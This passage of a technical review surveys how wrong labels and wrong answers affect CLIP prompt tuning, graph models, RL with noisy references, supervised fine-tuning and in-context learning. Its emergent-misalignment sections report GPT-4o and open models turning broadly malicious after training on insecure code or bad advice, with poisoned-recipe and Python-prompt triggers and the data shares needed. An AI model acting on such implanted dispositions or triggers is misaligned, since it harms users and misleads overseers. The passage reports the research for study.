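| GPT-2 (full fine-tuning) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters (LoRA) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters (LoRA) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

None of these tests was few-shot. The largest model lost the least accuracy with 40% of labels wrong, but Qwen2 is larger than GPT-2 and lost far more, ending close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama-2 unexpectedly improved with 30% of labels wrong, which suggests that single runs vary by several points.

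The main subject of the paper is where in the network the damage occurs. For each layer, it compared the internal representations of a model trained on flipped labels with those of a model trained on correct ones. The early layers stayed nearly the same. The later layers, which hold most of the information about the task, changed more, and the change generally grew with the error rate. Attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence which, changed little. Representations also shifted for test items whose predictions stayed the same, so accuracy understates how much the wrong labels altered the model. (The paper also covers question answering and translation, but training on wrong written answers has its own section.)

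### Prompt tuning keeps the class names fixed

CLIP can classify images without training examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing an image's feature vector with a text feature vector for each class. Prompt tuning trains only the vectors (commonly 16) in front of each class name. The names stay fixed, which limits the effect of wrong labels. "Dog" still enters the text encoder as "dog", even if many dog images are labeled "cat". In the standard method, CoOp, all classes also share the learned vectors, so a wrong label cannot change one class's text feature without affecting the others. A linear probe lacks these constraints because it learns a separate vector for each class from the labels alone.

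Wu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that prompt tuning resists label errors better than other ways of adapting CLIP. The following results from Niu and Xue, averaged over five image sets, show how well it resists them with 16 images per class.

| 16-shot accuracy | Symmetric 12.5% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 75% | Paired 25% | Paired 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp (ordinary loss) | 75.4% | 54.4% | 30.4% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
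| JoAPR | 76.4% | 71.4% | 59.7% | 70.5% | 55.1% |
| CoOp with generalised cross-entropy | 80.3% | 74.5% | 58.7% | 78.0% | 67.1% |
| NLPrompt | 81.9% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| Niu and Xue's method | 82.8% | 79.9% | 72.9% | 81.2% | 73.0% |

Plain prompt tuning loses 21 points as symmetric errors rise from 12.5% to 50%, so the anchors alone protect it only weakly. Changing only the loss function recovers most of those points. JoAPR uses training loss to separate clean examples from mislabelled ones, which relies on the order of learning described above. With paired errors it does much worse than changing the loss function, probably because 16 images with a consistent error leave no clear gap in training loss between the two groups.

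### Losses that discount confident disagreement

Ordinary cross-entropy loss makes prompt tuning fragile to wrong labels because an example's gradient on the class scores is larger when the model gives its label a lower probability. If p is the list of predicted probabilities, the gradient on the score of class i is p_i, minus 1 if i is the labelled class. If a pretrained model is nearly certain that an image shows a car, the gradient is therefore largest when the image is mislabelled "dog".

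Generalised cross-entropy multiplies this gradient by p_y^q, where p_y is the probability of the given label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The double-softmax method by Li and colleagues has no setting. It simply applies the softmax twice before computing the loss. With q for the result of the second softmax, the gradient becomes

p_i · [(q_i − δ_i) + (p_y − Σ p_j q_j)],

where δ_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The factor p_i is tiny for every class the model has ruled out, and for the class it is sure of, the bracket is close to zero. The table gives the total size of the gradient in a constructed 10-class example with an image labelled "dog". Generalised cross-entropy has its setting at 0.7.

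| CLIP's prediction | Ordinary cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Double softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% car | 2.0 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 50% car, 50% dog | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 99% dog | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With these losses, the model learns little from a label when CLIP confidently predicts a different class, but it still learns from images on which CLIP's prediction is uncertain. It therefore also learns little from a correct label when CLIP's confident prediction is wrong.

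Li and colleagues tested the method on full training sets, although several of these are small, with 33 to 80 images per class. They averaged accuracy over the last five passes through the data, so the results do not depend on a lucky stopping point. Across nine datasets with 80% symmetric errors, the double softmax reached 74.2% and NLPrompt 68.8%. With 40% paired errors, the double softmax reached 79.3%, NLPrompt 77.7% and ordinary prompt tuning 54.8%. In a test outside prompt tuning, on CIFAR-10 with 40% paired errors, the method did worse than ordinary cross-entropy, at 57.1% against 72.1%.

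They also prove that, for symmetric errors, training on wrong labels raises the expected loss on correct ones by at most η/(1 − η), where η is the error rate. The bound has this simple form because the double-softmax loss of any example lies in a range exactly one unit wide. At 20% errors, the bound is 0.25. At 50% it reaches 1, the width of the whole range, so the theorem guarantees nothing at or above that rate. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

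### When the model's own opinion filters the labels

All these methods rely to some degree on CLIP's knowledge of the classes, which varies a lot. In the tests by Li and colleagues, CLIP without further training recognised 88.2% of pet breeds but only 42.9% of the land types in EuroSAT's satellite images. On pets, ordinary prompt tuning with 20% paired errors lowered accuracy to 83.2%. On EuroSAT, training raised accuracy to 76.0% even when 80% of the labels were wrong.

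The most direct way to use CLIP's predictions is to drop every example whose label differs from them. Suppose that CLIP classifies 43% of images correctly, as on EuroSAT, and that 40% of labels are wrong, independently of CLIP's mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are spread evenly over ten classes, the filter keeps 28% of the images, and 91% of the kept labels are correct. In a 16-shot set, that leaves between four and five images per class, nearly all of which CLIP already classified correctly. If CLIP and the annotators confuse the same pairs of classes, only 53% of the kept labels are correct, compared with 60% before filtering.

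Li and colleagues tested a version of this filter that uses the model's current prediction in each pass through the data. With 80% paired errors on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, it reached only 12.8% accuracy. The prediction changes as the model trains, so a model that has started to learn the wrong pairing will probably keep the wrong labels and discard the correct ones. In the same test, NLPrompt reached 80% and the double softmax 81%, about the same as CLIP without fine-tuning (81.4%). On a set of textures, the double softmax reached 33.7%, nine points below CLIP without fine-tuning.

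Discarding all the labels also helped little. A method that trained the prompts only on CLIP's own predictions averaged 63.4% over the nine datasets, barely above the 62.5% with no training.

Replacing labels carries similar risks. On the texture images with 16 examples per class, Niu and Xue let CLIP relabel every image. This raised accuracy from 42.3% to 45.8% when 75% of the labels were wrong, but lowered it from 62.5% to 59.6% when 25% were wrong, because CLIP replaced some correct labels with wrong ones. Their method learns two sets of prompts per class, one meant to match the class and one meant to absorb misleading features. It changes a label only if the image fits the first set too poorly compared with the second. Its accuracy was 63.1% at 25% errors and 48.6% at 75%. On pet breeds, they compared it with DEFT, which accepts a label when its probability exceeds one half. DEFT was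 slightly better at 12.5% errors (88.8% against 88.5%) and ten points worse at 75%.

### Graph models have no opinion to start from

Graph foundation models are pretrained on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Most have no usable zero-shot classifier, so they cannot check labels before training. A common substitute is to train briefly on the given labels and use the resulting model to filter them. With full fine-tuning, this warm-up soon fits the wrong labels. *Towards Robust Adaptation of Graph Foundation Models under Label Noise* found that it also moves the features away from their pretrained state. The LoRA part of the paper's method fitted fewer wrong labels and moved the features less.

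Three of the four main datasets had only 20 labels per class, 60 to 140 in total. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than LoRA on all four when the labels were correct. With wrong labels, LoRA was more accurate in 14 of 24 settings. When half the labels were wrong at random, LoRA was more accurate on all four, by two to nine points. When 20% of the labels were wrong, mostly on hard items, full fine-tuning was more accurate on all four, though by only 0.1 points on one. LoRA's advantage is thus fairly reliable for heavy random errors but not for the errors that real annotators tend to make.

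The paper's method, PACT, trains a LoRA model and passes its predictions to a fully fine-tuned one. It also builds a prototype for each class, partly from the frozen pretrained features, which wrong labels cannot alter. Unless the LoRA model and the prototypes both support a label, PACT replaces it with a blend of the label and their shared prediction. On Cora, a set of research papers in seven fields, PACT reached 55.3% when half of the labels were randomly wrong, compared with 52.6% for LoRA and 48.8% for full fine-tuning.

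With fewer labels, PACT's accuracy in the same test fell to 50.2% with 15 per class, 40.9% with ten and 34.7% with five. Two rival methods designed for mislabelled graphs scored 23.1% and 20.5% with five labels per class, compared with about 14% for guessing. On Airports, a network of airports in four classes, all three methods were at or near the guessing rate of 25% with five labels per class. In the main tests on Cora and the two other citation networks, the developers also used 500 more mislabelled items, several times the number used for training, to choose settings and stopping times. Someone with only a handful of labels cannot do that, so even these low accuracies may be too optimistic.

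## What happens when the wrong labels are whole answers?

In the tasks so far, a wrong label is an incorrect class name. People who adapt a language model often give it whole written answers instead, and a wrong answer can do damage in more ways than a wrong class name.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce each given answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every wrong answer therefore affects the model, but what the model learns from it is uncertain. For example, if an answer in a set of car-repair questions tells a driver to ignore a brake warning light, training can make that answer more probable by teaching the model a false fact about brake lights, a careless method of diagnosing faults, or a general tendency to give harmful advice. The answer alone doesn't determine which of these the model learns. Learning isolated false facts may leave the model's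 other abilities intact. *Reason to Rote* found that an arithmetic model that had memorised wrong sums often still worked out the correct sum in its middle layers.

Reinforcement learning uses the answer differently. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. The model never copies the reference, so a wrong reference rewards nothing unless some attempt happens to match it. The widely used algorithm GRPO gives each attempt the score

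(r − μ)/σ,

where r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the attempts at that problem. With eight attempts, a single match scores +2.6 and the seven misses −0.4 each. If nothing matches, every score is zero and the reference has no influence on that step.

### Random wrong answers mostly go unrewarded

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,209 problems. They then made some of the reference answers wrong by adding or subtracting a number up to 10 and randomly changing the sign. For comparison, they trained the same model on a single problem, repeated to fill every batch.

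| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO | MATH500 test | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for a readable final answer, right or wrong | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| 1,209 problems, original reference answers | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| 1,209 problems, 60% wrong | 71.8% | 34.6% |
| 1,209 problems, 90% wrong | 67.8% | 31.2% |
| One problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

With 60% of the answers wrong, the average fell by only 1.3 points. But most of the gain from training did not depend on correct answers. The untrained model often failed to put its final answer where the checking program looks for it, and rewarding correct placement alone raised the average by 11 points (second row). Correct reference answers added another 7.2 points. The model kept 5.9 of those points with 60% wrong answers and 2.5 with 90%, so training is fairly robust at the first rate and much less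 so at the second. Wang and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint by its test scores, which hides any late decline.

The usual explanation is that the model rarely gives the exact wrong answer used as the reference. That seems right for most problems, but it doesn't fully explain the results. About 120 correct references remained in the 90% run, and if the other 1,090 had had no effect, the run should have done at least as well as training on a single correct problem. Part of the shortfall may come from dilution, since only about 13 of the 128 problems in each batch still had a correct reference, while another part of the training objective kept pushing the model towards more varied output on all of them. The model was probably also rewarded for matching some wrong references. By the step at which the run with original answers did best on MATH500, the model had attempted each problem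 nearly 1,000 times, so even a wrong answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would probably have come up. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, the 90% run fell short of the single-problem run by 0.9 points instead of 3.8, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

One test varied the reference answer to the single problem, which asks for a wind speed. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the dataset gives 12.8. This slight error did no visible harm. The model scored 74.8% on MATH500 with 12.8 as the reference and 73.4% with 12.7. When the reference was 4, an answer the untrained model sometimes gave, the model learned to produce it and scored only 57.0%. When the reference was a seven-digit number the model could never guess, it scored 64.4%, about the same as with no reference.

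### Wrong answers that the model already gives

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a larger experiment on this distinction. They call a wrong reference active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. The difference is one of degree, because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability. In eight attempts, an answer with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once 8% of the time, and one with a 10% chance appears at least once 57% of the time.

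In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive errors, the reference answers were replaced with strings the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they were replaced with wrong answers the model had just written, so the error was sure to earn a reward. Mistakes in a real answer key, which don't change during training, would fall somewhere between the two.

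| Share of references wrong | Six mathematics tests, inactive | Six mathematics tests, active | Three other tests, inactive | Three other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

(The untrained model scored 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the others.)

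Active errors were worse at every rate, and at 90% they left the model below its starting score. But between 30% and 70%, the two kinds of error differed by less than two points on mathematics. Inactive errors also did harm. Raising their rate from 10% to 30% lowered the score by 5.8 points, even though 560 correct problems remained. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that one problem can work nearly as well as 1,209. The two studies differ in model, problems and checkpoint selection, and the conflict remains unexplained.

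Methods that work for classifiers can fail badly when the labels are whole answers. With half of the references actively wrong, training only on low-loss examples scored 18.1% on mathematics, against 35.5% for ordinary training, because a low loss in reinforcement learning often means that the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed. A method that ignores the references and rewards agreement with the model's most common answer scored 36.9%, slightly better than ordinary training with those references.

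Yang and colleagues did better by combining the two sources. Their method replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has grown more frequent and has remained the most common over earlier passes through the data. With 50% errors, it raised mathematics accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% when the errors were active and from 36.1% to 44.9% when they were inactive. The method relies on the model improving on problems with wrong references by learning from those with correct ones. With 90% active errors, accuracy ended at 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model's.

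### Contaminated instructions in small models

Supervised fine-tuning has no such filter between the wrong answer and the model. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 11,265 pairs of instructions and answers. They corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers in one of four ways:

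- reversing the order of the characters;
- reversing the order of the words;
- swapping in an answer to a different question;
- swapping in a counterfactual answer, which has the right form but contradicts the facts or the request.

A language model then graded the results on 2,018 test questions. With 25% of answers irrelevant, accuracy averaged about 80%, and it declined gradually to zero as the share rose to 100%. The models learned the counterfactual pattern much sooner. Many followed it after training with only 25% counterfactual answers, and accuracy was about 25% at high shares. This is probably because irrelevant answers have no pattern to learn except "ignore the question," while counterfactual answers follow a consistent rule, "answer the question, but wrongly." Larger models followed this rule more readily, and Phi-4 Mini, the best model on clean questions, lost the most accuracy.

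Reversed text looked far worse. With 25% of the training answers reversed, accuracy fell close to zero for character reversal and to about 45% for word reversal. Both figures are somewhat suspect. The questions contain no cue for when to answer backwards, so a model trained on 25% reversed answers should reverse roughly a quarter of its own, yet the reported share was nearly 100%. Scaria and colleagues also reversed every output before grading its accuracy, which would turn an ordinary answer into nonsense. Another weakness is that they compared the corrupted models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the clean set. The lowest corruption rate was 25%, so the results show little about a set with one answer in twenty wrong.

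### From bad advice to bad behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control in which the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Training on the same code did not then lead to malicious answers to ordinary questions, so the model must have learned something from how the answers fitted the requests.

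In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with plain wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, partly because obvious errors led to absurd replies that the graders classed as incoherent.

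To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features (2.1 million here). Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The most effective one was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training data, and that amplifying a bad one is an easy way to make thousands of wrong answers more probable at once. The amplified character would be the general disposition in the brake-light example.

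Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when a grader rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The model can earn this reward easily because any wrong answer counts, whereas with a random wrong reference it would have to match one particular wrong answer.

### How large a share it takes

Few real training sets consist entirely of wrong answers, as those did. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code the threshold was 75%. The feature for dubious characters was already more active at 5%, before the tests detected any misbehaviour.

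Ouyang, T and Jin (2025, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples in each of four subjects. Their graphs show little misalignment in finance, health and law until more than 75% of the answers are wrong, and none from code at any mixture. (Their abstract and conclusion describe much more damage from 10% to 25% wrong answers than their results section does.) The threshold may be higher partly because they tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. A model that misbehaves in a few percent of sampled answers would usually show no misbehavior in such a test.

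The share of wrong answers in the training set seems to matter more than their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of the examples, about 295, gave roughly the same rate. In the OpenAI mixtures, 300 wrong answers among 5,700 correct ones produced no visible misalignment. The models and graders differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that correct answers counteract wrong ones. Training on 1% of the bad advice, 59 examples, had little effect unless the researchers chose the most influential ones and repeated them to keep the number of training steps the same.

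Wrong answers also differ in how much they affect a model. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it makes to the model's parameters with the change that makes misaligned answers more likely. Removing the most influential fifth of examples lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing examples at random had no effect. The most influential examples varied between models, so a list made with one model is only partly useful for cleaning another's data.

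Further training on a few correct answers almost eliminated the misaligned ones. After training GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, the OpenAI group trained it on 120 secure ones, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced the share to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The last examples in training therefore influence the model much more than their share of the data would suggest, and the OpenAI group advises developers to check those most carefully.

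### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Both remedies, dilution and later training on good answers, may leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code.

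In a second test, all the training examples were recipes, and only those with fish contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The model had linked wrong answers to fish and correct answers to other topics, so the correct examples did not cancel the wrong ones. A classifier similarly learns a wrong convention when errors cluster on similar items.

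Training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples after the insecure code brought the rate close to zero on standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python prompt, but this took far more than 120 examples. The OpenAI group tested its repair without prompts like the Python one, so the repair may have been less complete than it looked.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that larger models were more prone to it. Paulo and colleagues saw it in all the open models they tried, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement, because bad advice also produced more misalignment than insecure code in the OpenAI experiments.

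Schreiber and Goldstein also report that misalignment sets in late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoids it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found a smoother relation in a model trained on risky financial advice, where misalignment grew roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the training loss. Both findings can hold, because on a logarithmic scale a drop in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 adds as much misalignment as a drop from 2 to 1, though the smaller drop may barely change performance on the task. There may then be no safe point at which to stop, but continuing late in training may add considerable misalignment for little improvement on the task.

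The form of the training data matters as well as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), converting advice into a coding format, or the reverse, sharply lowered the misalignment rate. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written texts about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same texts did. Measured rates also depend on the graders and questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

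Nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments came from a language model that was told to be wrong. They share a source and a style, so a single bad character is a simple explanation for them. Accidental mistakes by many different people have less in common, so an instruction set with 10% such errors is more likely to reduce the model's accuracy than to change its character. A small set whose answers all come from one bad source is more worrying, since about 300 such answers were enough to change OLMo 3's character.

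## When do wrong examples in a prompt mislead a language model?

A wrong example in a prompt does no lasting damage to a language model. How much it affects the predictions made from that prompt depends mainly on whether the model could do the task without examples. A model can already sort film reviews into positive and negative, so the examples mostly show it which words to answer with. If the task depends on a rule that exists only in the prompt, such as the meaning of an invented word, the model can learn the rule only from the labels, and a single wrong label can badly mislead it.

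### When the model already knows the task

The best-known evidence that labels matter little comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They placed 16 demonstrations before each query and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's classes. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring the possible answers. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

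In a two-class task a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of four cases, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification. Replacing the texts of the demonstrations with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points. The models seem to have taken the format, the possible answers and the typical kind of input from the demonstrations, and the relation between input and label mostly from pretraining.

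The loss was small partly because several of the models had little accuracy to lose. Even with correct labels, they barely beat guessing on many classification datasets. MetaICL, a model with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations, lost the least (0.1 to 0.9 points). Min and colleagues suspect that this training taught it to ignore how inputs and labels are paired.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, studied the internal states of four open models to find out why label words can matter so little. One of their prompts asked whether one sentence follows from another, with "true" and "false" as labels. A second asked the same kind of question with "cat" and "dog" in place of "true" and "false". They copied the model's internal state at the last word of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. When the first prompt's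 answer was "true", the second prompt's output often changed from "dog" to "cat". In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, this worked best around layers 18 to 20. The earlier layers apparently compute an answer that does not depend on the label words, and the later ones convert it into the words used in the demonstrations. The "cat" and "dog" labels were consistent, so the experiment does not test wrong labels directly, but it suggests that a model which can already do a task needs little from its examples beyond the label words.

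Newer models appear to rely more on the labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the design of Min and colleagues with seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels. When three quarters of the labels were correct, five of the seven models improved with more demonstrations, mostly up to about eight. When a quarter or none were correct, more demonstrations lowered accuracy.

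### Random errors and consistent inversions

In a two-class task, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about the classes, but labels that are always wrong are as informative as correct ones because they define the same task with the class names swapped. A model that learns well from demonstrations should therefore follow consistently wrong labels, and its accuracy on correctly labelled queries should fall far below 50%.

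Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* that flipped labels can mislead large models more than small ones. Their prompts had 16 demonstrations per class, with between 0% and 100% of the labels flipped. Small models' accuracy stayed nearly flat and was often no lower than guessing even when every label was flipped. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels on more than three quarters of the queries. Size was not the only factor, since the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing.

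When Wei and colleagues also replaced the label words with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can use only by learning from the demonstrations, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written instructions, made the PaLM models better at learning such arbitrary labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. The second effect helps when a prompt's labels contain mistakes. But a large model that can learn an unusual labelling scheme can also learn an annotator's consistent misunderstanding.

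Small open models are more flexible than this early result suggested. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on flipped demonstrations. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight demonstrations in the prompt, include these:

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Predictions that follow the flipped labels |
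|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts cannot override the ordinary meaning of label words at this size, and cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts predictions that equal both the true label and the flipped one, which no prediction can do. The table supports a weaker conclusion. On film reviews, eight flipped examples took the model from almost always using the ordinary meaning to using it about half the time.

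On news topics, about 35% of the predictions matched neither the true topic nor the flipped one, so the flipped examples mostly caused confusion. On duplicate questions, the flipped examples raised accuracy by 31 points compared with no examples. Without examples, the model had done worse than guessing, and it evidently gained more from seeing the form of the task than it lost from the wrong labels.

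In the study by Wang and colleagues, all seven small models scored better on queries with flipped labels after seeing flipped demonstrations than after seeing none. This is compatible with the 2023 experiments, in which small models tended to stick to the labels' ordinary meanings. Such a model starts with a very low score on flipped queries, so it can improve a lot without following the inversion on most of them.

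### Demonstrations as evidence against a prior

These results make sense if a model weighs the demonstrations against what it expected beforehand. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula. For a rule that the model initially finds unlikely, such as the inverted meaning of "positive", the log-odds after N consistent demonstrations are

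b + γ · N^(1 − α).

Here b is the log-odds with no demonstrations (negative for an unlikely rule), γ is the strength of the evidence from each demonstration, and α makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. The probability that the model follows the rule is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

In a constructed example with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model follows the unlikely rule 2% of the time with no demonstrations, 12% with four, 24% with eight, 50% with sixteen, 84% with 32 and 98% with 64. The evidence accumulates smoothly, but the behaviour appears to switch within a fairly narrow range. Someone who tested only up to eight demonstrations could easily conclude that the model cannot learn the rule. With the same γ and α but a prior twice as strong (b = −8), the model would need four times as many demonstrations to follow the rule half the time.

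The curve also fitted the results of a test with flipped sentiment labels. Most of the work used the same Llama model as the table above. The full formula, which has a further term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, predicted the model's answer probabilities on five sets of yes-or-no questions with a correlation of 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to the same models' averaged behaviour, so the close fit is better evidence for the S-shape of the curve than for anything like this calculation happening inside the network.

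All the demonstrations in those tests agreed with each other, but the formula assumes that each label counts as evidence against any rule it contradicts. If that also holds for mixed labels, then in a two-class task each correct label favours the ordinary meaning and each wrong one favours the inversion. The net evidence is then proportional to 1 − 2η, the factor by which symmetric errors also multiply the gap between class averages. With random labels it is close to zero, and the model falls back on its prior. For film reviews the prior is good, so the model loses little accuracy, but it has no such prior for a rule it has never encountered.

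### One wrong example when the rule is new

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, built two tasks of this second kind. In operator induction, the prompt shows equations with a question mark in place of the operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model must work out whether the question mark means plus, minus or times and solve a new one. In the invented-word task, the model reads lines such as "zandolex vundelka means purple sheep" and "zandolex plintovar means purple scarf", and must give the colour of a new "zandolex" object.

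| Accuracy with correct demonstrations | Operator, no examples | Operator, eight examples | Invented words, no examples | Invented words, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35% | 88% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 75% | 7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 91% | 8% | 93% |

Without examples, the models did about as well as guessing, so any improvement with examples came from the prompt. Jiao and colleagues then corrupted one example. In a prompt about addition, one line might read "7 ? 2 = 5", which is right for subtraction. In the invented-word task, one "zandolex" object would be blue. They tried the wrong example at each position, with three random draws per position, and compared each result with that of the uncorrupted prompt. With four examples, this gave 720 comparisons per model for the operators and 1,200 for the invented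 words.

One wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across all models, tasks and positions, and by up to 58 points in operator induction. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct. The models reasoned step by step before answering, so hasty guessing does not fully explain the errors.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the wrong example's misleading content rather than from having one fewer correct example. Accuracy with six correct examples was within three points of accuracy with eight in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, and six points lower in the other. In the prototype classifiers described earlier, by contrast, over a third of the drop came from having fewer correct examples.

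The errors also tended to follow the wrong example. In operator induction, when the wrong example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Random choice between the two wrong operators would give about 50%.

A reasoner that weighed the evidence sensibly would not make these mistakes. Suppose it has no preference among the three operators and thinks each example has a 10% chance of being wrong, split evenly between the other two operators. After three examples of addition and one of multiplication, the odds in favour of addition are (0.9/0.05)² = 324 to 1. After seven and one, they are about 34 million to 1. However, the prompts did not warn that an example might be wrong, and a model that makes no allowance for mistakes has no consistent way to interpret a prompt whose examples conflict.

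### Where the wrong rule takes hold

Jiao and colleagues traced the failure through the network's layers with two tools. One was a set of linear probes, each trained on the model's internal state at one layer to detect whether a given operator appears among the demonstrations. With one corrupted example, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operator, most clearly from about layer 5 to layer 20. This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it sounds, because the probes' training examples included prompts in which only one of four demonstrations showed the operator. The probes had therefore learned to detect an operator from a single example.

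The other tool, the logit lens, converts the internal state at each layer into word probabilities, as though the network ended there. The prompts for this test asked for the operator's name. Neither operator had noticeable probability until the last layers. In one example, the correct operator had a probability of 53% near the end of the network when all the demonstrations were correct. When one of the four demonstrations was wrong, the correct operator had 39% and the corrupted operator 22%. The model seems to represent both rules in early layers and select between them in late ones.

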